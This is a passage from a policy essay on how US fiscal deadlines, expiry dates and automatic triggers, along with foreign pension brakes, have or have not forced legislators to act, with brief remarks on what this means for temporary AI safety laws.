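| 2021 | 2026 | 5 years | Congress passed no major reform of the fund; by the 2024 report the date was 2036 |

Congress has responded to danger less reliably than the table suggests, because the table leaves out years when the lead time was short and Congress passed no major reform. Lead times were seven years in 1994 and 1995 and five in 1996, while Congress and President Clinton fought over Medicare savings without agreeing. They were eight, seven and six years in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and again no major reform followed. A short lead time may make reform more likely, but the fund has often had one for several years before any reform passed.

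Legislators also did not always act because of the date. The Congressional Research Service notes that Medicare savings generally came as part of larger budget laws. The 1997 act came from a drive to balance the whole federal budget. The 2010 reform was chiefly meant to extend health insurance to uninsured people, and its Medicare savings helped cover the cost. An exhaustion date eight years away may have made those savings easier to defend, but it probably did not produce the law.

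The fund's finances also depend on more than legislation. After the 1997 act, the projected exhaustion date moved from 2001 to 2008, then to 2015 and 2025 in the next two reports. The trustees credited the act, a campaign against fraud and a strong economy, and nobody has separated their effects. The 12-year gain in 2010 is the clearest case of a law moving the date, but high unemployment and slow wage growth erased five of those years in the next report.

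Between the 2021 and 2024 reports, the date moved from 2026 to 2036 for other reasons. Employment and wages grew faster than the trustees expected, which brought in more payroll tax. Spending during the pandemic was lower than forecast, and newer data reduced the projected cost of hospital and home health care. A change in how the government calculates payments to private plans also delayed the date. In 2025, higher spending moved the date three years earlier, to 2033, where it remains. At that point the fund could pay 89 percent of its costs.

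Postponements of the projected exhaustion date since the 1997 report total 60 years. The 2010 law accounts for 12 of them, and the 1997 act, fraud control and economic growth together account for another 24. Most of the remaining 24 came from the economy, lower costs or revised estimates. Over the same period, worsening projections made the date earlier by a total of 28 years, and Congress contributed to that too. The 2003 law that created Medicare's drug benefit also raised payments to rural hospitals and private plans, and the 2017 tax cuts reduced the fund's income.

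### Have the dates worked?

A defender of exhaustion dates can point out that the feared event has never happened. The best evidence is from 1983, when Congress passed unpopular measures it had avoided for years, on a timetable that closely matched the fund's. Ordinary politics had failed in 1981, and the commission had failed in 1982. The sudden agreement of January 1983 is hard to explain without the prospect of late pension payments that July.

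The date was effective because the default consequence was near and unmistakable. Tens of millions of people would have noticed a missing payment and known whom to blame. More distant exhaustion dates have prompted little action. Since 2012, every trustees' report has projected that Social Security's combined funds will run out between 2033 and 2035. That consistency leaves little reason to doubt the forecast, yet Congress has passed no comprehensive reform, and its most recent changes increased the shortfall. Uncertainty about the forecast therefore can't be the main reason for the delay.

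Delaying reform means that larger changes are needed later. In 2021 the trustees calculated that immediately raising the payroll tax from 12.4 to 15.76 percent would keep Social Security solvent for 75 years. If Congress waited until 2034, the rate would have to rise to 16.6 percent, an increase a quarter larger. If Congress cut benefits instead, the cut would have to be 21 percent immediately or 26 percent in 2034. Senator Thom Tillis, a sponsor of the PROMISE Act, said that modest reforms Congress considered in 2010 would have secured the programme for 75 years but would now add less than two years.

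Each year that Congress delays a Social Security tax increase saves money for older taxpayers who would have paid more from 2021, and people who start work in the 2030s pay the difference. The negotiators in 1983 couldn't shift the cost to anyone else, because the program was going to run short of money within the year.

Delay sometimes turns out well, too. A legislator who refused to cut Medicare in 2021, when exhaustion was projected only five years off, could have said in 2024 that the problem had eased without any pain. Disability benefits offer a similar example. But those who waited were lucky, as the failure of the 1979 Social Security forecast shows. Errors of that size are a reason to keep a large reserve and review a programme often rather than count on good news.

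How much harm a late decision does depends largely on how fast the remedy works. Congress could act in April 1983 and protect the July payments because the government already had a working tax system and could change the rates at short notice. It could not have saved that summer's payments by raising the pension age, which takes decades to do fairly. Each year of waiting rules out some of the slow remedies and leaves the quick, blunt ones. Many precautions against AI risk, such as strong security, also take a long time to put in place.

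## Do expiry dates and penalties written into law make legislators act?

In 1983 a shortage of pension money forced Congress to act. Congress has also tried to create such pressure itself, by writing expiry dates and automatic penalties into law. One such penalty led to a large deficit-reduction deal in 1990. More often Congress has moved the date, and sometimes it has let the penalty take effect.

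### The deficit targets of 1985

The federal deficit reached $212 billion in 1985, or 5.1 percent of the economy. The House, the Senate and President Reagan disagreed about what to cut, so Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached a plan to a bill that Congress had to pass to raise the legal ceiling on federal borrowing. Their law, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, set a yearly limit on the deficit that was to fall to zero in 1991, and left later Congresses to find the savings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

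Each August, the White House and congressional budget offices would forecast the coming year's deficit. If the forecast was more than $10 billion over the limit, Congress had less than two months to pass savings. If it failed, the President had to order automatic cuts, officially called a "sequester", half from defence and half from other programmes. Within each half, almost every programme lost the same percentage. Social Security, Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and several other programmes were exempt, and Medicare could lose at most 2 percent. Gramm later said the aim was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action".

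The Supreme Court struck down the enforcement procedure in July 1986 because it let an official who answered to Congress decide what spending cuts the President had to make. The deficit limits were also proving harder to meet than Congress had expected. In September 1987 Congress gave the enforcement role to the White House budget office and postponed the deadline for balancing the budget by two years.

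| Fiscal year | Deficit limit in the 1985 law | Deficit limit in the 1987 law |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion |
| 1991 | Zero | $64 billion |
| 1992 | – | $28 billion |
| 1993 | – | Zero |

The new schedule required a reduction of only $8 billion in 1989, the budget that Congress would write just before the 1988 elections. The limits were also easy to get round. The size of the cuts depended on a forecast made in August, so Congress could meet a limit by selling assets or delaying payments until they fell outside the forecast. The actual deficit exceeded the original or revised limit every year from 1986 to 1990. Congress let the penalty take effect only in 1986 and 1990, and the cuts were small both times.

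In 1990 the economy slowed and the deficit grew. By October the White House budget office expected a deficit of $147.3 billion, against a limit of $64 billion. The law required cuts of 34.7 percent in eligible defence spending and 31.6 percent in other eligible programmes. Faced with these cuts, President George H.W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, including tax increases that Bush had promised not to make.

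They also gave up the fixed deficit targets, as the Bipartisan Policy Center explains. Congress instead capped the spending it sets each year and required savings to offset any new law that cut taxes or increased benefits. Congress could control what laws it passed, but a recession could push the deficit over a fixed target whatever Congress did. The old law let Congress suspend the limits in a recession, but only by passing another measure.

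Some people thought the original targets were working. Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, pointed out that federal spending had grown by 1.4 percent a year after inflation since the law passed, compared with 4 percent a year between 1980 and 1985. But Reagan's military build-up was levelling off by then too, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from the law's. The 1990 agreement is better evidence because it came just as very large cuts were about to begin, though it took five years, a postponement and a slowing economy to produce it.

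### The automatic cuts of 2011

Congress tried again in August 2011, also as part of a deal to raise the borrowing limit. The Budget Control Act capped annual spending for ten years and set up a joint committee of senators and representatives to find another $1.5 trillion in savings. If Congress enacted less than $1.2 trillion of those savings, automatic cuts starting in January 2013 would make up the difference.

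The cuts were supposed to be unacceptable to both parties. Half would come from defence, which Republicans were expected to find intolerable, and half from domestic programmes, which would hurt Democrats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* (2015), lower interest on the debt was assumed to provide 18 percent of the $1.2 trillion, which left $984 billion to cut, or about $109.3 billion a year for nine years.

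The committee announced on 21 November 2011 that it had failed, probably in part because of how the penalty was designed. The cuts would not start for more than 13 months, after a presidential election, so each party could hope to negotiate from a stronger position later. The penalty also left out much of what the parties disagreed about. It raised no taxes, so a legislator who cared most about avoiding a tax increase might prefer the penalty to a deal. Social Security and Medicaid were again exempt, and cuts to Medicare were again capped at 2 percent. As critics had said of the 1985 law, people defending an exempt programme had less reason to offer savings from it.

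Congress then postponed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's total by $24 billion. The cuts took effect on 1 March 2013 and removed $85.3 billion from that year's budget. Seven agencies put more than 770,000 employees on unpaid leave for one to seven days, according to *2013 Sequestration* (2014), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO reported later that year that public housing authorities had helped about 41,000 fewer very poor households with their rent than in 2012. Most agencies had begun planning in 2012, but doubt about whether the cuts would happen delayed their decisions. A penalty that people doubt can therefore do extra harm when it takes effect, because they have not prepared for it.

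After the first year, the law made most of the cuts by lowering the annual spending caps. Congress raised those caps in four laws, each covering two years. The table combines figures from the 2015 report and the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Original 2011 cap | Cap after automatic cuts | Cap Congress finally set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,066 billion | $967 billion | $1,012 billion |
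| 2015 | $1,086 billion | $995 billion | $1,014 billion |
| 2016 | $1,107 billion | $1,017 billion | $1,067 billion |
| 2017 | $1,131 billion | $1,040 billion | $1,070 billion |
| 2018 | $1,156 billion | $1,064 billion | $1,208 billion |
| 2019 | $1,182 billion | $1,091 billion | $1,244 billion |
| 2020 | $1,208 billion | $1,119 billion | $1,289 billion |
| 2021 | $1,234 billion | $1,145 billion | $1,299 billion |

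Until 2017, Congress reversed only part of the automatic cuts. From 2018, the spending caps were higher than those it had set in 2011, before the automatic cuts lowered them. Congress also stopped offsetting the increases in full. The 2013 law replaced the cancelled cuts with other savings, but the 2018 law added $290 billion in spending and only about $38 billion in savings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits*.

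Meanwhile Congress kept extending the separate automatic cuts to Medicare and some other benefit programmes, eventually moving their end date from 2021 to 2029. The cuts were meant to be an intolerable penalty, but Congress came to use the savings routinely to help pay for higher caps.

The law did restrain spending for a while. The spending that Congress sets each year fell by 17 percent after inflation between 2011 and 2018, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act* (2019). Some of that fall came from the end of recession spending and smaller budgets for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the caps clearly contributed. But the threat did not produce the broad agreement on taxes and benefits it was meant to force.

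### The cliff at the end of 2012

The automatic cuts were originally due to begin just as several tax cuts expired. The largest were the income tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which Congress had already extended for two years in 2010. A temporary payroll tax cut and emergency unemployment benefits were also ending. Together, these changes would have reduced the deficit by $502 billion in one year and probably caused a recession, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The “Fiscal Cliff” and the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012*.

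Congress passed a settlement on 1 January 2013, hours after the tax cuts had expired, and President Obama signed it the next day. It dealt with the parts of the cliff in four different ways:

- It made the lower income tax rates permanent for individuals with taxable income up to $400,000 and couples up to $450,000, but let the top rate rise from 35 to 39.6 percent.
- It extended emergency unemployment benefits and many business tax breaks through 2013, and some family and education tax credits through 2017.
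- It postponed the automatic spending cuts to March.
- It let the payroll tax cut lapse, so workers paid two percentage points more.

Whether the deadline worked depends on what the settlement is compared with. It added nearly $4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with letting every change take effect. But its tax provisions raised $618 billion compared with continuing all the temporary tax cuts except the payroll one, according to an Obama administration figure in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of the Tax Provisions in the American Taxpayer Relief Act* (2013). Many Republicans opposed any increase in tax rates, but rates would have risen for everyone if they had blocked the bill, so the expiry date gave Obama leverage to raise taxes on high earners. On spending, which had its own penalty, the result was another delay.

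### Seventeen patches for doctors' pay

In 1997 Congress tied Medicare's fees for doctors to a spending target that depended partly on economic growth. If spending on doctors' services went over the target, a formula would cut fees in later years until spending was back in line. The target covered the whole country, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests would still have faced the same fee cut as everyone else.

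Medicare's physician fees fell by about 5 percent in 2002, the only time Congress let a full year's cut under the SGR formula go through. Between 2003 and April 2014 it passed 17 laws to override the formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). These patches lasted from one month to two years. Congress needed five of them to cover 2010, and three times that year it let one patch expire before enacting the next.

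Patches were attractive partly because Congress's accounting method reduced their official cost. In 2006 Congress replaced a 5 percent cut with a one-year fee freeze, but required the next year's fees to be calculated as if the freeze had never happened. This increased the cut due in 2008 to 10.1 percent, and official forecasters had to assume that it would take place. That assumption lowered the patch's ten-year cost from $27 billion to about $3 billion, according to *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR* by the American Medical Association, which lobbied against the cuts. Later patches used the same method, and by January 2012 the scheduled cut was 27.4 percent.

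As the threatened cut grew, it became less believable, but removing it looked more expensive because forecasters still had to assume it would happen. In July 2012 they estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. Spending on doctors then turned out lower than expected, and by February 2013 the estimate had fallen to $138 billion. That July, a House committee voted 51 to 0 for a bill to replace the formula, but Congress still passed two more patches before replacing it.

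The last patch expired at the end of March 2015, and a 21.2 percent cut legally took effect on 1 April (Twiddy, 2015, *Sustainable growth rate repeal*). Doctors' payments did not fall at once, because Medicare must wait about two weeks before paying an electronic claim. The Senate voted 92 to 8 for repeal on 14 April, as that wait was running out, and Obama signed the bill two days later. Congress accepted an estimated $141 billion increase in deficits to repeal the formula, according to the law firm Parker Poe.

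The patches had some success in controlling costs. Ten of the 17 froze fees, and none raised them by more than 2.2 percent in a year. The threat of a 20 percent cut may have made doctors more willing to accept a freeze. But Congress took 12 years to replace a formula that it was never again willing to apply in full.

### Two expiry dates on the same day

Two temporary policies were due to expire at the end of 2025. The first was the 2017 personal income tax cuts, which Republicans had made temporary mainly to satisfy a Senate budget rule. That rule stops a bill from passing by simple majority if it adds to deficits in the long run. The second was an increase in subsidies for people who buy their own health insurance under the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare). Congress introduced the increase in 2021, during the pandemic, and extended it in 2022.

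Congress made the tax cuts permanent in July 2025, almost six months before they were due to expire. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, and a budget procedure let them pass the bill without Democratic votes. Few in either party wanted every tax cut to expire, since Democrats objected mainly to those for high earners. The expiry date gave Republicans a reason to act that year, but the lower rates were already one of their priorities.

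The health subsidies mattered most to Democrats, who were in the minority and needed Republican votes. In October, Senate Democrats refused to support a bill to fund the government unless it extended the subsidies. The resulting shutdown lasted a record 43 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2025). CBS News reported that it ended when a handful of Senate Democrats broke with their party. In return, Republican leaders promised only a vote on the subsidies. In December, the Senate rejected both an extension and an alternative (Breheny and Rosenow, 2025, *Congress delays action on ACA enhanced premium tax credits*), and the subsidies lapsed on 31 December.

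Eight days later, on 8 January 2026, the House passed a three-year extension of the subsidies by 230 to 196, with 17 Republicans in favour, after four Republicans had joined Democrats in December to force a vote against their leaders' wishes (Michigan Public, 2026). Some senators said they were close to a compromise, but Congress had still not restored the subsidies by November.

Obamacare enrolment fell from 22.1 million people in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026 (Stonehill, 2026, *Obamacare Enrollment Falls by Nearly 3 Million in One Year*). The government attributed the drop to its action against fraudulent enrolments, while health analysts put more weight on the lost subsidies. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the total does not show how much each contributed.

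There is good evidence that cost played a part. *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes* (2026), a survey report from the health research organisation KFF, found that half of the people who had kept marketplace insurance said their health costs were "a lot higher". KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) reports that enrolment fell by 15 percent in states using the federal website but only 6 percent in states running their own, some of which replaced part of the lost money. The federal action against fraud may also explain some of that gap.

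Democrats have promised to restore the subsidies after winning Congress in November 2026. But people must choose a plan by 15 December for coverage that starts in January, and the new Congress does not meet until 3 January (Henderson 2026, *ACA Subsidies Deadline*). Even if Congress acts quickly, many people will already have chosen a plan, or gone without one, based on the higher prices.

### Reform, extension or penalty

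These cases ended in different ways, and several of them ended in more than one way.

| Law | Reform or permanent settlement | Extension or postponement | Penalty or lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 deficit targets | The 1990 deficit deal | Balanced budget moved from 1991 to 1993 | Small cuts in 1986 and 1990 |
| 2011 automatic cuts | None | Two months' delay, then four laws raising the caps | Cuts from March 2013 |
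| 2001 and 2003 tax cuts | Most made permanent in 2013 | Two years, in 2010 | Higher rates for top earners |
| Doctors' fee formula | Repeal in 2015 | 17 patches | The 2002 cut |
| 2017 personal tax cuts | Made permanent in 2025 | None | None |
| Enhanced health subsidies | None | Three years, in 2022 | Lapse at the end of 2025 |

Only the 1990 deal clearly achieved the penalty's purpose, which was to make legislators agree on a way to reduce the deficit. The 2015 repeal and the 2025 tax law show that legislators can settle a deadline permanently without solving the problem behind it, since both increased deficits.

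Research on temporary laws helps explain why extensions are so common. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that an expiry date makes inaction favour a law's opponents. They no longer need to win a vote to repeal it, because its supporters must win one to keep it. *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), by E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson, found that expiring laws strongly influence Congress's agenda, because committees return to a subject when a programme's legal authority is about to run out. But legislators may still disagree about what to do, and an extension is usually the easiest bill to pass. Of the 18 laws that blocked cuts to doctors' fees, 17 kept the formula behind the cuts.

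An expiry date sometimes has almost no effect. Congress normally passes one law to authorise a programme and another to fund it, and it can keep funding the programme after the authorisation lapses. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion of such spending for 2024. Congress can ignore an expiry date for years if people notice no change when it passes.

Gersen saw a strong case for temporary laws when a risk is new, because legislators can act early and revise the rules once they know more. The same reasoning applies to AI, but when a temporary safety law expires, its protection disappears unless legislators renew it. Companies that dislike the rules would only need a stalemate to get rid of them, as opponents of the health subsidies did in 2025. A scheduled review, like California's yearly review of its AI definitions, avoids that danger because the existing rules stay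 in force until legislators replace them, but it puts less pressure on anyone to act.

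## Do triggers hold when their condition is met?

With a trigger, nobody has to guess years ahead when action will be needed. But once the condition is met, someone still has to act or allow a painful formula to take effect. Medicare's funding warning, which only calls for a response, has produced almost nothing. Automatic rules have a mixed record. Congress has cancelled its own, while pension formulas abroad have often taken effect, though governments tend to soften them once the effects become painful.

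### Medicare's funding warning

Congress created the 45 percent warning in the same 2003 law that added a drug benefit to Medicare. The percentage refers to the share of Medicare's spending that dedicated income, mainly payroll taxes and patients' premiums, does not cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2020) calculates this share for 2012. Spending was expected to be $585.0 billion and dedicated income $289.3 billion, leaving a gap of $295.7 billion, or 50.5 percent of spending.

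Once two annual reports in a row have produced a warning, the President must send Congress a bill within 15 days of submitting the next budget. Party leaders have three working days to introduce it, and committees must report a bill by 30 June. If the House has not voted on a suitable bill by 30 July, then a month later a member backed by one-fifth of the House can force a vote on taking one out of committee. The Senate's procedure is weaker, because opponents can still block a final vote by refusing to end debate. Either chamber can also set its own procedure aside by a simple majority vote.

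The trustees issued seven warnings between 2007 and 2013 and have issued one every year since 2018. Only the first led to a presidential proposal. In February 2008 George W. Bush sent Congress a bill to charge better-off patients more for drug coverage, limit malpractice awards and promote electronic records. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *The ABC&D's of the Trigger* (2008), Medicare's actuaries expected it to lower the 2013 share from 45.1 to 44.9 percent. The share would have passed 45 percent again a year later. The bill met the legal requirement but barely touched the problem, and Congress did not act on it. In July 2008 the House switched off the fast procedure for the rest of that Congress, and in January 2009 it did the same for the next one.

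Presidents have also disputed the duty itself. The Bush and Obama administrations both argued that the Constitution bars Congress from ordering a president to propose laws. The Congressional Research Service doubts this, since the President would still decide what the bill contained. However, there is no penalty for ignoring the duty. Davis (2026) notes in *Medicare trustees release annual report on Medicare's financial status* that neither the administration nor Congress has complied with a warning in the past nine years.

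The Medicare Trustees (2026) issued the ninth consecutive warning in June. They expect the share to pass 45 percent in fiscal year 2026, the first year of their forecast, so the rule no longer provides the seven years of lead time it was meant to.

### Was 45 percent the wrong thing to measure?

Critics said from the start that the measure was a poor guide to Medicare's health. *The Policy Implications of Medicare's New Measure of Financial Health* (Moon, 2005) found no justification for the figure in the law or in the report that accompanied it. By design, general revenue pays about three-quarters of the cost of doctors' services and the drug benefit. The same law created both the warning and the drug benefit, which Moon, a former Medicare trustee, said would help raise the general revenue share from 35 percent in 2005 to 42.4 percent in 2006, much closer to the level that triggers the warning.

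The measure also favours some remedies over others. The Congressional Research Service calculated how large three changes would have to be to lower the 2012 share from 50.5 to 45 percent.

| Change | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Higher payroll taxes | $32.5 billion |
| Lower spending on hospital care | $59.0 billion |
| Lower spending on doctors and outpatient care | $108.2 billion |

Raising the payroll tax, which looks like the easiest remedy, could let Congress pass the test without reducing the general revenue spent on doctors and drugs. The new money would go into the hospital fund, which cannot pay for either. Cutting spending on doctors would save the Treasury far more but count least toward the test, partly because patients' premiums would also fall.

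In *Trustees' Report Focuses Attention on Misguided Medicare "45-Percent Trigger,"* Greenstein, Kogan and colleagues (2006) argued that the rule was designed to keep income tax increases out of any solution. They also objected that it treats the interest on the hospital fund's bonds as a subsidy, which could bring the warning forward by up to eight years. They preferred a trigger based on Medicare's share of the economy or of the federal budget. The Senate Budget Committee bulletin defended 45 percent as the first round number below half, chosen so that the warning would come before general revenue paid for most of Medicare.

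The critics have the stronger argument, and the flaws gave Congress a defensible reason to ignore the warning. But the flaws were probably not the main reason, because Congress has also let years pass without reform when the hospital fund was close to running out, even though that measure is much less disputed.

### Cuts that Congress keeps cancelling

Congress's 2010 pay-as-you-go law includes an automatic penalty. The White House budget office records the cost of new tax and benefit laws on a five-year scorecard and a ten-year scorecard. If a year's laws add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, the five-year scorecard shows $2 billion for each year and the ten-year scorecard shows $4 billion. If a balance remains when a congressional session ends, the law requires across-the-board cuts in benefit programmes large enough to remove the larger of the two balances.

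No president has ever had to order the automatic spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) found that between 2010 and 2025 Congress kept $17.07 trillion off the ten-year scorecard or erased it afterwards. Some or all of the cost of 82 laws never reached the scorecards, because Congress called it an emergency or the law said not to count it. Five more laws erased existing balances.

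The largest of these wipes came in November 2025, when Congress set both scorecards to zero in the law that ended that autumn's government shutdown. That year's laws, above all the tax act, had left a balance of $529 billion for 2026. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* put the resulting cuts at up to $200 billion, because the PAYGO law exempts many programmes and the remaining ones were too small to cover the full balance. With the balances erased, the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) found in January that no cuts were necessary.

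Like the scheduled cuts to doctors' fees, this penalty became less credible as it grew. It is also easy to cancel, because Congress only has to add one sentence to a bill that must pass anyway. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, argues in *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* that the law has still stopped many costly bills from coming up at all. That may be true of small bills, which nobody would attach to a larger law to protect them, but the law did not stop the big ones.

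### The Medicare board that never met

The 2010 health reform contained a trigger that would have been harder to escape. Each year Medicare's chief actuary would compare the five-year average growth in spending per patient with a target. If growth exceeded the target, a 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board would propose savings. The health secretary would carry them out on 15 August unless Congress passed a law that saved as much in another way. If the board had no members, the secretary would have had to write the proposal, so leaving it empty would not have disabled the trigger.

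According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), no president nominated any members because the condition was never met. Forecasts in 2015 and 2016 had projected that savings would first be necessary in 2017. Spending then grew more slowly than expected, and a new target formula was due to take effect in 2018, so the projected date moved to 2021. The House had also switched off its fast procedure for the board's proposals in 2013, 2015 and 2017.

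Congress repealed the board in February 2018. The 2010 law barred it from rationing care, raising premiums or cutting benefits, so most of the savings would have come from the people and companies that Medicare pays. John McDonough, who helped draft the law, described the opponents of this and similar measures as "groups that would have faced the sharp end", according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Several ACA cost-check measures repealed, delayed* (2018).

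The condition was never met, so nobody knows whether Congress would have let the savings happen. But Congress abolished this trigger while keeping the 45 percent warning, which costs nobody anything. That suggests Congress objected to a trigger that might cost somebody money.

### Sweden's pension brake

Several countries have gone further and let a formula change people's pensions. This appeals to politicians because they can avoid the blame for voting for a cut (Weaver 2011). In the best-known example, Sweden's main public pension pays current retirees from current contributions, but also keeps an account for each worker that normally grows in line with average wages. Pension promises therefore rise with average wages, but the money to meet them also depends on how many people are working, so the two can grow at different rates.

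The formula divides the pension system's assets by the pensions it owes to get the balance ratio. The assets are the reserve fund plus the value of future contributions, which is one year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying money in and getting it back as a pension. If the average contributor is 42 and the average pensioner 72, weighted by the sums involved, that time is 30 years. If the balance ratio falls below one, accounts and pensions grow more slowly.

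Suppose contributions are 3 a year and the fund holds 8. Assets are 3 × 30 + 8 = 98, so if the system owes 100, the balance ratio is 0.98. If wages rise by 3 percent, accounts would normally grow by 3 percent too, but now they grow by only 0.9 percent, because 1.03 × 0.98 is about 1.009. Pensions already in payment always rise by 1.6 percentage points less than accounts, in exchange for a higher starting pension, so they would fall by about 0.7 percent instead of rising by 1.4 percent. Once the system's finances recover, pensions can grow faster than wages until they have caught up.

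The calculation behind Sweden's automatic balance mechanism for pensions uses only past data and leaves no room for discretion. Settergren (2019), in *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism*, says the mechanism's designers considered more intelligent, forward-looking rules but rejected them because they expected such rules, or the people applying them, to give way under political pressure when pensions had to be cut.

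In the 2008 financial crisis, the reserve fund lost much of its value and the balance ratio fell below one for the first time, so the brake required a cut in 2010. The cut was so large that the government changed the calculation to make it smaller at first, which left more of the adjustment for later (Center for Retirement Research, 2011). Pensions still fell in 2010, 2011 and 2014. The pension cuts became an issue in the 2010 election, and pensioners received tax cuts that made up for some or, at times, all of the loss.

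The brake worked, but not quite as intended. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2010* (2011) records that the cuts turned the system's deficit into a surplus. But some of the cost moved to the general budget, which the design was supposed to prevent. Since 2017, Sweden has made the brake gentler by spreading each correction over three years, so in the example above pensions would rise by about 0.7 percent a year instead of falling.

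Even in its softened form, the Swedish rule did more than the American pay-as-you-go law. The cuts began without a vote, and politicians who wanted to shield pensioners had to find the money.

### Germany, Canada and the wider record

Germany adjusts pensions each July for changes in wages, contribution rates and the number of pensioners per contributor. If that last ratio rises by 1 percent, pensions grow by 0.25 percent less. German law forbids an outright cut, so when the formula would have produced one in 2005, 2006 and 2010, the government froze pensions and recovered the difference by holding down later increases. Without this catch-up rule, pensions would rise after good years without ever reflecting the bad ones. De Tavernier and Boulhol, who reviewed such rules for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, report that Germany suspended the catch-up rule in 2018 to keep the standard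 pension at or above 48 percent of average pay until 2025. Parliament restored the rule in 2022, but in late 2025 it extended the 48 percent floor to 2031.

Every three years, Canada's chief actuary calculates the lowest contribution rate that would pay for pensions over the next 75 years. If the legal rate is lower and the federal and provincial finance ministers cannot agree on a remedy, a default applies for three years. The contribution rate rises by half the difference, and pensions stop rising with inflation. For example, if the legal rate were 10 percent and the calculated minimum 10.4 percent, workers and employers would pay a combined 10.2 percent. The threat is credible because the default is unpleasant but bearable for both contributors and pensioners.

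Canada has not had to use the default, because the legal rate has stayed above the minimum. It may have come close in 1998. The government dismissed the chief actuary that year, and he reportedly said that officials had pressed him to change his assumptions after early calculations showed the rate falling just below the minimum. People who cannot stop a trigger's consequences may try to influence the measurement that sets it off.

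By 2021 about two-thirds of OECD countries had some automatic adjustment in their pension systems, beyond ordinary increases for prices or wages. De Tavernier and Boulhol describe enough cases to show which of these rules run into problems, but they did not calculate how many survive.

| Country | Automatic rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Increases of as little as 0.25 percent a year while the system was short of money | Pensioners protested; parliament went back to inflation-based increases in 2018 and suspended the rule in 2019 |
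| Slovakia | Pension age rises as fast as life expectancy | Abolished after three years |
| Italy | Lower starting pensions as people live longer | The government postponed the first change from 2005 to 2010 |
| Netherlands | Cuts when a pension fund's assets fall too low | Several funds cut pensions after 2008; the government later suspended part of the rule |
| Finland | Lower starting pensions as people live longer | Still in force in 2021, when it reduced new pensions by 4.3 percent |

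Seven of the countries had a rule meant to balance the whole pension system, as Sweden's does. By 2021 only the German, Dutch and Swedish rules had required cuts in pensions that people were already receiving, and governments had softened all three. Rules that affect future retirees in small, frequent steps, like Finland's, have been easier to carry out. Italy had difficulty partly because it had combined ten years of change into a single adjustment.

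Broad political support also helps triggers hold. Sweden's main parties designed their pension system together and have kept its principles, whereas a new German government withdrew an earlier formula in 1998, a year after its predecessor passed it. Ordinary legislation is no safer than a trigger. In 2011 the Czech parliament scheduled indefinite increases in the pension age, but five years later it capped the age at 65.

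### Bans that took effect if the regulator was late

In these pension systems, formulas replaced a decision, whereas in 1984 the US Congress used an automatic default to make a regulator decide on time. Companies were burying hazardous waste or pouring it into pits, and many legislators no longer trusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop them. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments required the agency to set treatment standards for each type of waste by fixed dates. Under provisions that lawyers called "hammers", if the agency missed a date for the most dangerous types, companies could hardly dispose of that waste on land.

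The first hammer, for solvents and dioxins, was due to take effect on 8 November 1986, and the EPA published its rule the day before. It issued the next rule, for another group of especially dangerous wastes, on the due date in July 1987. The remaining wastes came in three batches. For the first two, due in 1988 and 1989, a missed date triggered only a milder restriction, which let companies keep using landfills if they certified that they had no practical alternative. The EPA left some wastes under that restriction until the last batch, which it finished on the final day, 8 May 1990, when any waste still without a standard would have been fully banned.

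The same law also set deadlines with no default that would take effect if they were missed, and the EPA missed important ones. A better test for deciding which wastes count as toxic was due in March 1987 and appeared three years late. Rules on air pollution from waste sites were due in May 1987, but the first came in 1990 and the next in 1994. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found in a 1985 study that the EPA had met only 14 percent of the deadlines in environmental laws.

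Companies normally gain from delaying a regulation they dislike, but hammers reversed that incentive. A late rule would have left chemical companies with nowhere to put their waste, so they needed the EPA to finish. The agency could not waive the ban by itself, although it could grant extensions of up to two years where the country lacked treatment plants. The extensions made the threat more believable, because carrying it out would not have shut down whole industries overnight.

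A milder default worked less well. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the Food and Drug Administration's draft rules would become final if the agency had not issued finished rules by November 1992. It missed the date and issued them two months later. Most of those involved could tolerate the draft rules, so they had little to lose if the agency missed the date.

Comparing hammers with plain deadlines may overstate the hammers' effect. Congress attached hammers to the rules it cared about most, and the EPA might have hurried those anyway. The agency may also have met the hammers by moving staff from other rules, which would have caused some of the delay in those rules. Still, the EPA's habit of finishing on the last day or the day before is hard to explain without the hammers.

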